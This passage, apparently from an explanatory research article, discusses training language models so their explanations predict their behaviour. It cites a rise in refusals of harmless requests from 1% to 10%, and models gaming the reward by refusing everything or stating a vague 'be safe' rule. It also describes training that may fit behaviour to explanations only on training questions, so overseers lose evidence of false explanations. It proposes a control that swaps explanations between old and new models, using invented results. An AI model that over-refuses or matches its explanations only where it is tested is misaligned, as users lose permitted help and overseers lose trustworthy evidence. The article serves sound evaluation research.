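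A change in behaviour is a benefit if people want the model to follow the stated rule and it does so generally. If a model's stated rule is to refuse requests for hate speech, most people would rather training made it refuse them than corrected the explanation. A more predictable model is also easier to oversee. But the change may do more harm than good if the stated reason is worse than the real one. A heart disease model that ignored age to match its explanations would be more predictable but probably less accurate at diagnosis. Pres and colleagues warn that their method could discourage strategies that work but are hard to put into words, although general-knowledge scores hardly changed in their experiments. However, the model trained on its responses refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

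A model can also earn the reward trivially. If it claims to refuse everything, and does, it is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation, which is hard to contradict but useless for predicting what the model will do. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues penalised needless refusals, required the rules to specify what the model would and wouldn't do, and chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who would probably disagree about a vague rule.

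The greater danger is that the model changes only on the questions used in training. The heart disease model might stop using age for the common profiles in the training set but still use it for patients with unusual symptoms. Before training, a test on common profiles would have exposed the false explanation. After training, the model passes that test, and its overseers lose the evidence that would have led them to look further. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training changes only the behaviour it samples. Pres and colleagues found that improvements carried over to some kinds of request held out of training, but they expect the method to miss rare behaviour, and they didn't test it on requests designed to expose failures.

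### How to tell the two apart

A reader who sees only the answers, as in Hase and Potts's experiments, can detect when a model has become more predictable in general, but not when it has changed specifically to fit its explanations, because that change may be predictable only to someone who has read the explanations.

A better control would keep a copy of the model from before training and swap its explanations with the trained model's. The same reader would predict each model's answers twice, once using that model's own explanations and once using the other's. The comparison should include only original questions that both models answered the same way, because otherwise an explanation might support an answer the other model never gave. The table shows invented results for the two extreme cases.

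| Answers to predict | Explanations used | If the explanations improved | If the behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's | Old | 70% | 70% |
| Old model's | New | 85% | 70% |
| New model's | Old | 70% | 85% |
| New model's | New | 85% | 85% |

Most evaluations compare only the first and last rows, so they can't distinguish the two cases, which differ only in the middle rows. If the new explanations also help to predict the old model, they contain information about it that the old ones lacked. If the old explanations now help to predict the new model, its behaviour has moved towards what they describe. Each figure also needs a baseline without explanations, in case one model is easier to predict.

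Cheah and colleagues' results need a control like this. They used the original model to label which insertions mattered and didn't measure how much its decisions changed during training. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions shifting towards those outdated labels.

Developers could instead try to prevent the behaviour from changing. In one run, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's responses, which kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself, but it would let developers add this training at the end without changing the behaviour they had already tested. The penalty is harder to apply to a chain of thought, because the reasoning comes before the answer and may help to produce it. For example, a model that learns to write that it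 is deferring to the user may start to defer more often.

Exchanging explanations shows what changed. To find out whether the change holds everywhere, testers have to repeat the comparison on kinds of questions not used in training, including rare and deliberately awkward ones. If the old explanations predict the new model well on familiar questions but no better than before on unfamiliar ones, the model has learned to match its explanations only on the kinds of questions used in training.
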